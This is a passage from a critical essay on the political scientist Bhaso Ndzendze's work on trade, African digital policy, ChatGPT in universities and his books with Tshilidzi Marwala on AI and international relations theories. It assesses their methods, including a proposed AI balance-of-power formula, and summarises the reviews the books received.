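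To test this, they compared countries' technological readiness scores with the foreign direct investment they received, using the ten highest and ten lowest scorers in the World Economic Forum's competitiveness index from 2009 to 2018. The two measures were positively correlated in six of the top ten countries and five of the bottom ten. Both measures fell from one year to the next equally often in the two groups, 21 times out of a possible 77. Ndzendze and Marwala concluded that there was no rigid Matthew effect and that poor countries could attract investment by improving their technology.

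The first conclusion does not follow from this test, because the Matthew effect is about the size of the gap. If a rich country's yearly investment grows from US$100 billion to US$110 billion and a poor country's grows from US$1 billion to US$1.1 billion, both gain 10 per cent, but the gap widens by almost US$10 billion. The advice to poor countries also has little support. A positive link in eleven of twenty countries is about what chance would produce, and the low scorers seemed even more likely to attract investment in years when their readiness fell.

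Ndzendze had used much the same method, with the same weakness, in his study of Chinese and Japanese exports. This continuity is better evidence of how he moved from trade to technology than anything he has said about it. He kept asking who gains from whom and using annual country data to answer.

By early 2021 he was writing about AI by name. That January, Thought Leader, a South African commentary site, published his article with Marwala on liberalism and AI. In February it published his own article on the South African military in the 4IR, in which he argued that national security no longer has geographical limits. In August he and Melissa Card wrote *AI will change the study of psychology* (2021) for the Mail & Guardian, on one of his undergraduate subjects. They suggested that psychologists could use AI models to repeat experiments without human subjects, which researchers have since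 tried with language models. They mistakenly describe John McCarthy, who gave AI its name, as having trained as a cognitive psychologist, when he was a mathematician.

### The research unit and Africa's digital policies

Ndzendze planned the 4DPRU, his research unit on digital policy, when he became head of department. He wanted political scientists to understand technology and the university to have closer ties with industry. The unit existed by 2022, when he signed *Introduction to Digital Policy Studies* as its head. Its members have included Tinuade Ojo, who reviewed his book on Sino–South African trade, and the doctoral students Mancha Sekgololo and Zimkhitha Manyana. Manyana is also described as a co-founder.

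Ndzendze is the founding editor of *Digital Policy Studies*, the unit's journal. He wanted it to publish free-to-read empirical research from any discipline on how people create, obtain, use and throw away technologies. He was still editor-in-chief in 2025, when the linguist Sizwe Dlamini edited a special issue on African languages and wrote its opening article, *Introduction to the Special Issue 'African Languages in the Digital Age'* (2025).

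Ndzendze's main policy work on technology is *What is Africa's Digital Agenda?* (2021), a brief he wrote for APRI with its founder, Olumide Abimbola, and the policy adviser Faten Aggad. They collected African governments' plans for digital technology and found that all but a few countries had one in some form. Mauritius, Egypt, Kenya and Senegal had separate digital strategies. Gambia, Namibia and Gabon included their aims in national development plans, and Ghana and Zambia spread theirs across several documents. Most governments wanted networks, online public services and training in digital skills.

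Abimbola and his co-authors reported that Gambia's plan was meant to raise the share of people using the internet daily from 20 to 90 per cent by 2021, but the figure was 23.7 per cent in January of that year. Their overall finding is about documents, so it cannot show how much governments had achieved.

Part of the brief compares what China and the European Union do in Africa, a subject close to Ndzendze's trade research. Huawei had built as much as 70 per cent of the continent's 4G base stations. The EU's aid, about €20 billion a year, gave it influence over the rules African governments adopted. The brief recommended that Africans lead these partnerships, with private companies and civil society involved, and not copy other regions' policies wholesale. Ndzendze presented the findings at a webinar in October 2021, which APRI summarised in *State of Africa's Digital Agenda* (2021).

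Several members of the unit turned to world politics in *AI, global dynamics and the implications for Africa*, a 2023 Mail & Guardian article they signed collectively. They feared an AI arms race in which autonomous weapons would blur the line between war and peace and a few powerful countries would make better decisions than everyone else. But they pointed out that American and Chinese researchers had written 9,660 AI papers together in 2021, five times as many as in 2010, while American and British researchers had written 3,560. They concluded that rivals can cooperate when both benefit, and that other governments should promote joint research too.

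The figures come from Stanford University's AI Index. They do not show that the two governments chose to cooperate, because scientists pick their own co-authors, and many kept working together while Washington was restricting chip exports to China. The growth was also ending. The next edition of the index, published weeks after the article, reported a rise of only 2.1 per cent between 2020 and 2021. The unit also argued that the United States gained more from the exchange, because China had filed 51.69 per cent of the world's AI patents in 2021 and the United States 16.92 per cent. But patent filings are a poor measure of know-how, and China received only about 6 per cent of the AI patents granted that year.

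They ended with Africa, where they counted five countries that had "enacted AI laws": Botswana, Egypt, Mauritius, Tunisia and Zambia. They seem to have confused laws with strategies. Egypt and Mauritius had national AI strategies, which set out a government's plans but are not legally binding, and none of the five appears to have had a general AI law. The 2021 brief had instead undercounted when it called Egypt the only African country with an AI strategy, since Mauritius had published one in 2018.

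African governments have since written many more AI strategies. The African Union adopted one for the continent in 2024, and by 2025 more than a dozen countries had their own, including Rwanda, Senegal and Kenya. None seems to have passed a comprehensive AI law by then. South Africa published a policy framework in October 2024. The OECD's *Presidential Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution* describes it as a first step towards a full policy, but there was still no full policy in June 2026. Networks remain the priority across the continent. In April 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, found that 57 per cent of the African technology policies it tracked dealt only with digital infrastructure.

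### ChatGPT, the humanities and universities

In *Humanities and social science educators must embrace ChatGPT (for now). Here's why* (2023), published in the Mail & Guardian two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Ndzendze argued that lecturers should accept the tool. Many universities were considering a return to supervised written exams at the time. He called ChatGPT a good development and gave two reasons not to worry about cheating.

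Ndzendze thought lecturers could stay ahead of ChatGPT because it could give only a limited number of answers to the same basic question. A lecturer could collect these in advance and load them into plagiarism software. He also expected many students to avoid handing in similar work, knowing that their classmates had the same tool. In his view, ChatGPT's answers were also too shallow to replace study. It could not cite sources within a text, had no information published since 2021 and gave contradictory answers on specialised facts. A student who kept asking it for more would end up doing the research anyway. He rated its work as that of an average student at best and thought it could not produce a dissertation without considerable innovation.

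Most of these limits are gone in 2026. Chatbots can search the web for recent publications and cite their sources. They produce long, detailed papers, work far above the level of an average student and can draft much of a dissertation. Collecting answers in advance was never a strong defence, because a chatbot words its answer differently each time and a student can ask for another version. Ndzendze did limit his claims to the tool "in its current rendition", and his title includes "for now". His advice to test principles and techniques as well as content is still sensible, but it protects take-home essays less than he hoped, since the models can apply techniques too.

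He took a broader view of technology in *The 4IR and the Humanities in South Africa* (2024), an open-access book he edited with the philosopher Asheel Singh and the development scholar Suzall Timm. The book originated in 2019, the year he joined the department, at a conference where humanities scholars discussed the 4IR. The editors argue that the 4IR changes both what the humanities study and how they study it, but is not wholly bad. They take its critics seriously, citing one who calls the term a flag to rally commercial interests, and they point to the roughly 200 Kenyans who worked on ChatGPT and then lost their jobs.

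In their preface, the editors trace innovation from the printing press to the internet to show that it serves states and armies as well as markets. They say the American military paid for the first computer network in order to control its nuclear weapons. The military did pay, but the people who ran the project mainly wanted researchers to share scarce computers, so this example is weaker than the editors suggest.

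The ten chapters cover subjects including women in government budgets, indigenous languages and the use of voters' data in Kenyan, Senegalese and Ugandan elections. Ndzendze co-wrote two of them. In one, he, Singh and Timm compared university-industry cooperation with patent applications, again using the World Economic Forum's scores. In the other, he and Sekgololo extended the Google study to include American searches for South African party leaders. The book's summary describes a "predictive pattern" in such searches, a much bolder phrase than anything in the 2020 article.

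By June 2026 he was more worried about AI in universities. In *The new national AI policy panel must consider higher education internationalisation* (2026), an article for the *Sunday World*, he wrote that AI had "upended the very fundamentals" of teaching and assessment, and that employers would ask whether graduates had done their own work. He wrote it after the government published a draft national AI policy in early April and withdrew it on 26 April because it cited some publications that did not exist, a typical sign of AI-generated text. He had noticed unreliable citations in 2023, and they were still a problem.

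Ndzendze himself complained that the draft ignored how AI affects cooperation between universities in different countries, and gave the department of higher education no part in carrying out the policy. He asked how two universities can run a joint degree if one allows AI and the other does not, and how South Africa's qualifications authority can check foreign degrees that students may have earned with AI's help. He proposed that the country work out a "South African Consensus" on AI in education, because UNESCO's international guidelines date from 2019, before ChatGPT.

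He asked these practical questions as the head of a university's foreign partnerships. He seems to have published little else on AI under his own name in 2025 and 2026. The two books he has been working on are about African wars and African states that ruled their neighbours.

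## The collaboration with Tshilidzi Marwala

Tshilidzi Marwala, an AI engineer, was using AI to study war while Ndzendze was still at school. In 2011 he and Monica Lagazio published a book on computer models that predict conflict between pairs of states from seven variables. Two of these variables, how democratic the states are and how much they trade, correspond to two of the three theories in Ndzendze's doctoral thesis.

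Marwala was a professor at Wits until 2008 and then dean of engineering at UJ, according to the United Nations. He was UJ's vice-chancellor from January 2018 to February 2023, throughout the years he and Ndzendze wrote together. He then became rector of the United Nations University, the UN's research and teaching body in Tokyo.

Marwala knew machine learning and had written on how AI affects economic theory. Ndzendze knew IR theory and was used to testing claims against annual country data. Nobody has published an account of who wrote what. In the preface to *Artificial Intelligence and International Relations Theories* (2023), the two write only as "we", and the publisher credits them jointly with every chapter. The content of several chapters follows Ndzendze's thesis and trade studies so closely that he probably drafted much of them.

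### Two books and a chapter

Their first book, *Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies in International Relations* (2021), covers world politics topic by topic, including war, trade, investment and diplomacy. They refer readers to it for two of the second book's main arguments, on misinformation and automation, so they had already worked these out by 2021. That year they also contributed a chapter on South Africa and the Fourth Industrial Revolution to an Oxford Handbook.

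The second book, *Artificial Intelligence and International Relations Theories*, examines the theories one by one. Ndzendze and Marwala point out that large events have often produced new theories of international relations, as decolonisation produced postcolonial theory. They ask whether AI requires another and answer that the existing theories are enough if scholars modify them. The university's undated record lists 19 Scopus citations for the book.

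They seem to have published nothing together since. Marwala still writes often for South African readers, but the Daily Maverick's list of his columns from February 2024 to October 2025 includes none written with Ndzendze. His usual co-author there is Letlhokwa Mpedi, who succeeded him as vice-chancellor.

### Narrow and general AI

Narrow AI can do one kind of task, such as recognising faces. Artificial general intelligence, which did not exist when Ndzendze and Marwala were writing, would apply what it learned in one area to others, as people do. They wrote that AI lacked common sense and needed new training even for closely related problems. They cited experts who thought general AI was "decades or even centuries away", and concluded that AI could not take over government, diplomacy or military command.

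Amelia Arsenault, a doctoral student at Cornell University, welcomed this. Arsenault (2023), in *Review*, took it to mean that there was no reason to fear that superintelligent AI would soon replace today's political actors, and she thought such fears could mislead policymakers. Her version is more reassuring than the book, where Ndzendze and Marwala also say that AI can be dangerous.

The description is now out of date. In late 2026 a single general-purpose model can write software, prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and work for hours on tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. Models still make mistakes that a competent professional would not, and people still make the decisions about war and diplomacy. Forecasters disagree about when AI will match people at everything, but the shortest serious estimates are now a year or two.

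The inference was weak even in 2023, because the limits of the systems then in use did not show how fast they would improve. Ndzendze and Marwala had some reason for caution, since they describe how AI's founders expected machines of human ability within a decade or two of the 1960s. But those failed predictions show that forecasts about AI are unreliable, whether the forecast is "a decade" or "centuries".

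Arsenault also complained that Ndzendze and Marwala had neglected the question of whether autonomous systems could become actors in world politics, which would trouble realists, who see states as the main actors. They do ask in an earlier chapter whether AI is only a tool or a separate level of analysis, but they don't return to the question in the chapter on realism, where it would have mattered most.

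### The AI balance of power

Realists hold that states compete for power because no authority above them can protect them. Neoclassical realists add that a state's strength also depends on its economy and society, and on how well the government can turn these into military power. Ndzendze and Marwala build on this with a measure of how two states compare in AI:

AI balance of power = (I + P + X) − R

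I is a country's average innovation score, for example from the World Economic Forum. P is the number of AI patents with industrial or military applications that only this country holds and that it has used in the past ten years. X is technology's share of its exports, allowing for the change since the previous year. R is the rival's total on the same three indicators.

In their example, a state scores 7, 20 and 50, and its rival has a total of 60. The result is 77 − 60 = 17, so the first state leads by 17. But just before this, they say that a positive result means the state is behind. Only the example follows from the formula, so the rule must be a slip.

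A bigger problem is that the three indicators have different units. Here is an invented comparison:

| Indicator | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation score (out of 7) | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| AI patents | 300 | 400 |
| Technology share of exports (%) | 30 | 20 |
| Total | 335.5 | 424 |

State A leads on innovation and exports but trails by 88.5 overall because patents make up most of both totals. With realistic patent numbers, which run into the thousands for large countries, the other two indicators would barely affect the totals. Converting each indicator to a common scale would fix this, but Ndzendze and Marwala don't do so.

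Arsenault objected to counting patents at all, because two patents can differ completely in purpose and importance, and because software is much harder to count than tanks. For example, counting the patent filings that Ndzendze's research unit cited in the Mail & Guardian would put China far ahead of the United States, but counting patents granted would favour the United States. Elsewhere in the book, Ndzendze and Marwala conclude that the United States leads in military uses of AI.

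The formula also leaves out research funding and the number of AI engineers, which they had just called important. It has no term for how well a government can use what its companies invent, which is the main point neoclassical realists add. It also omits computing power. *AI, Geopolitics, and National Security (Chapter 8)* (2026) describes AI rivalry as increasingly about chips, data centres and the ability of institutions to adopt the technology. Few political scientists would have put chips first in 2022, but a useful version of the measure would now have to include them.

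In the same chapter, Ndzendze and Marwala suggest that information warfare could resemble mutually assured destruction, in which nuclear powers do not attack each other because the victim could still destroy the attacker. The comparison is doubtful. Nuclear deterrence works because everyone would know who had attacked and the damage would be unbearable. But the source of a disinformation campaign is often uncertain and its effects are limited, so states run such campaigns all the time.

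### Voters, trade and manipulated information

In his thesis, Ndzendze had applied democratic peace theory to wars between undemocratic governments. In the book, he and Marwala discuss democracies and distinguish two versions of the theory. In the "monadic" version, democracies are more peaceful towards everyone, because voters and parliaments restrain their leaders. In the "dyadic" version, they are peaceful only towards each other.

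They think AI weakens the monadic version most. Citizens get information, form an opinion and put pressure on the government, which then chooses diplomacy or war. If someone feeds the public deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio made with AI), citizens can no longer tell what is true, and this restraint on the government fails at the first step. Drones weaken it further, because a government that sends fewer soldiers needs public consent less.

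This mechanism is plausible, but Ndzendze and Marwala do not test it. Their main example is the Bush administration's claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which persuaded many Americans without AI. Manipulation could also turn people against a war, so it makes voters' influence less reliable but does not always make war more likely. Manipulation would endanger peace between democracies only if it convinced one democratic public that another democracy was an enemy.

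Arsenault wrote that Ndzendze and Marwala assert a negative correlation between AI and democracy without explaining it, and that they do not specify how democracies and autocracies differ in their approach to AI. Both criticisms are too strong. Ndzendze and Marwala mention surveillance, bots and governments that block online platforms. They include a table in which democracies have open, collaborative research but strict rules on data, while authoritarian states have plenty of data but a hierarchical culture. However, the table is about who is better at building AI, and Arsenault was more interested in how governments use it. The correlation itself is weak evidence, because the number of free countries began to fall around 2005, well before the AI boom.

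Ndzendze and Marwala make a similar argument about economic interdependence. They expect automation to disrupt the supply chains that now link many countries. States that trade less as a result would have less to lose by going to war, which is the opportunity-cost argument of the thesis. Rukiye Kaya Yetiş (2024), who teaches at the Turkish police academy, criticised them in *Bhaso Ndzendze & Tshilidzi Marwala, Artificial Intelligence and International Relations Theories* for not explaining how AI has changed economic relations or how its effect differs from that of globalisation.

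She could have added that the one measured effect of AI on trade in their introduction is an increase. When eBay introduced machine translation, American exports through the site to Spanish-speaking Latin America rose by about 17.5 per cent. AI also creates new dependence, since very few countries can make the chips it needs. The net effect on trade could be positive, in which case the theory would predict less war.

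Ndzendze and Marwala are more hopeful in the closing chapter, where they argue that AI could help states estimate each other's military strength, so that fewer governments would start wars out of overconfidence or because a rival had bluffed. Ndzendze had made this argument in a 2018 newspaper article, so his interest in AI predates his 2020 articles on Google. The argument resembles the idea in his thesis about rulers who misjudged their neighbours, but those rulers were wrong about a government's support at home, and better estimates of its weapons would not have corrected that. Ndzendze and Marwala also do not reconcile this hope with their earlier chapter, in which AI makes information less trustworthy.

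### Military AI and hegemony

In hegemonic stability theory, the leading state needs both economic and military power. Ndzendze and Marwala add advanced military AI, because they expect it to become a large part of military strength and because the leader in AI will help write the rules for its use. In their restated theory, conflict becomes less likely near a state that leads in military AI and whose economy keeps its relative size or grows. The risk of conflict rises when a rival closes the gap in military AI spending.

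Their evidence is the rivalry between the United States and China. In 2017 Chinese start-ups received 48 per cent of the world's venture funding for AI, and the trade war followed. This is a single coincidence, and the theory is not about trade wars. The graphs that link spending gaps to the outbreak of war use hypothetical numbers. Ndzendze and Marwala also accept that total military spending is still an adequate measure, since fully autonomous weapons remain some way off. Ndzendze used that measure for Kenya in his thesis, so for now the AI version of the theory makes no new predictions.

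The chapter also brings together conflicting claims from the two authors' earlier work. In Marwala and Lagazio's model, two states with equal military strength are less likely to fight if both know that they are equal. Hegemonic stability theory, however, predicts more danger as a challenger approaches equality. Ndzendze and Marwala try to reconcile the two by suggesting that a rival's arms build-up causes alarm even if the resulting equality would be safe. They could have used Marwala's model to test this on past conflicts, and it is a pity that they did not.

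Another difficulty is that hegemonic stability theory is about states, while private companies develop most of the technology. Ndzendze and Marwala acknowledge this and compare the US$54 billion that six large American companies spent on research with the roughly US$4 billion that the Defense Department planned to spend on AI. The first figure covers all kinds of research, so the gap in AI spending was smaller than the difference between these figures.

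### Foreign investment and dependency theory

Dependency theory began with Latin American economists such as Raúl Prebisch and Celso Furtado. They divided the world into a rich core and a poor periphery, and argued that the periphery stays poor because of the role it plays in the core's economy. Later writers such as Fernando Henrique Cardoso stressed that the way foreign capital and technology enter poor countries leaves those countries unable to sustain their own growth.

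To see whether this pattern is continuing, Ndzendze and Marwala give a fuller version of the 20-country test from their newspaper article on the Matthew effect, covering 2009 to 2017. The high scorers are mostly in western Europe and the low scorers mostly in Africa. For each country the book reports the correlation between yearly changes in technological readiness and in foreign investment. A correlation of 1 means that they always rise and fall together, and −1 means that they move in opposite directions. (The book wrongly describes −1 as the absence of a relationship.)

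The correlation was positive in twelve countries and negative in eight, but none was statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Sweden, at 0.68, and Singapore, at −0.67, came closest, but in opposite directions. The data also have some odd jumps. Nepal's readiness score, for example, rises from 2.5 to 4.2 in 2011 and falls back to 2.63 a year later, which looks more like an error than a change in the country.

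Ndzendze and Marwala conclude, as in the article, that there is no permanent Matthew effect. Kaya Yetiş mistakenly reports the opposite finding, that some countries receive investment regardless of performance. The results support neither reading, because eight yearly changes per country are too few to find a link between readiness and investment, if there is one.

The test also does not fit the theory well. For Cardoso, foreign investment was one of the means by which rich countries kept poor ones dependent. Foreign investment in Ethiopia rose by 620 per cent in this period, but a dependency theorist would want to know who owns the factories and where the profits go. Ndzendze and Marwala say that later studies should examine whether the money leads to better technology, but they still predict that the periphery will grow and the core will shrink, which nothing in the test supports.

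Arsenault's strongest criticism is that this chapter omits the poorly protected workers who train AI systems, the dominance of American technology companies and the jobs that automation could destroy. The first two are close to what dependency theorists have always studied, and they would have been better evidence about AI than a general technology score. Ndzendze did address such workers a year later, in the book he edited with Singh and Timm.

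### African languages and other theories

The most distinctive part of the book is about language in Africa. After independence, leaders such as Julius Nyerere, who translated Shakespeare into Swahili, treated language as part of building a nation. Ndzendze and Marwala think AI could help by preserving threatened languages and translating between them. They also argue that people who can describe a technology in their own language can better adapt it to local needs. They want global standards against bias in AI, and they want African governments to treat minority languages more fairly.

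One of their examples is OBTranslate, a Nigerian app with a library of 2,000 African languages. Africa has about that many languages, and most have too little written text to train a translation system, so the app's coverage was probably thin. They also cite the South African lawyer Christof Heyns, who drew on ubuntu, an African ethic of shared humanity, to argue that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human supervision. Kaya Yetiş saw the opportunities for languages but found the section lacked a real theoretical discussion of AI, which is fair because most of it is about language policy.

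The section on constructivism, a theory about how ideas and language shape politics, has a similar gap. Its case study is the Ems telegram of 1870, an account of a diplomatic meeting that Otto von Bismarck edited to sound insulting and gave to the press. The French also misread the German word "Adjutant", which means a senior aide, as their own word for a junior officer, and war soon followed. This is a good story about a new technology and a misunderstanding, but Ndzendze and Marwala do not say what AI would change.

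Feminist and green theory get shorter treatment, focused mainly on the shortage of women in technology companies and AI's energy use. In *Book Review*, Maksim Nikulin (2024) of RUDN University in Moscow found the coverage uneven, with realism treated more fully than the critical theories.

### Combining the theories

Ndzendze and Marwala end by arguing that no single theory can explain AI's effects. They think the traditional theories are better at predicting relations between states, and the critical ones are better at explaining inequality within states and suggesting what to do about it. They see power, which both realists and critical theorists study, as a good place to start combining the two approaches. Ndzendze also combined theories at the end of his thesis, but there he specified a sequence of conditions leading to war. In this work, he and Marwala leave the combining to others and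 expect more debate than agreement between the theories.

Arsenault called this a pragmatic way forward. Kaya Yetiş thought Ndzendze and Marwala had mostly failed to create the dialogue they recommend, and had summarised the theories more than applied them. The book's layout supports her view, since each theory has its own chapter or section and they never use two together on a full case. The clash between Marwala's conflict model and hegemonic stability theory would have been an obvious choice.

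All three reviewers found something to praise. Arsenault admired the project's ambition and the authors' refusal to treat AI as a person. Kaya Yetiş called the book an excellent starting point, and Nikulin thought its approach was original. Neither Ndzendze nor Marwala seems to have replied to the reviews in print.

Nikulin also thought that Ndzendze and Marwala slightly overestimated AI's influence, since many new technologies have had little effect on world politics. That was a reasonable doubt in 2024, but it is harder to defend now that AI is central to the rivalry between the United States and China. Ndzendze and Marwala underestimated the abilities of the technology itself.
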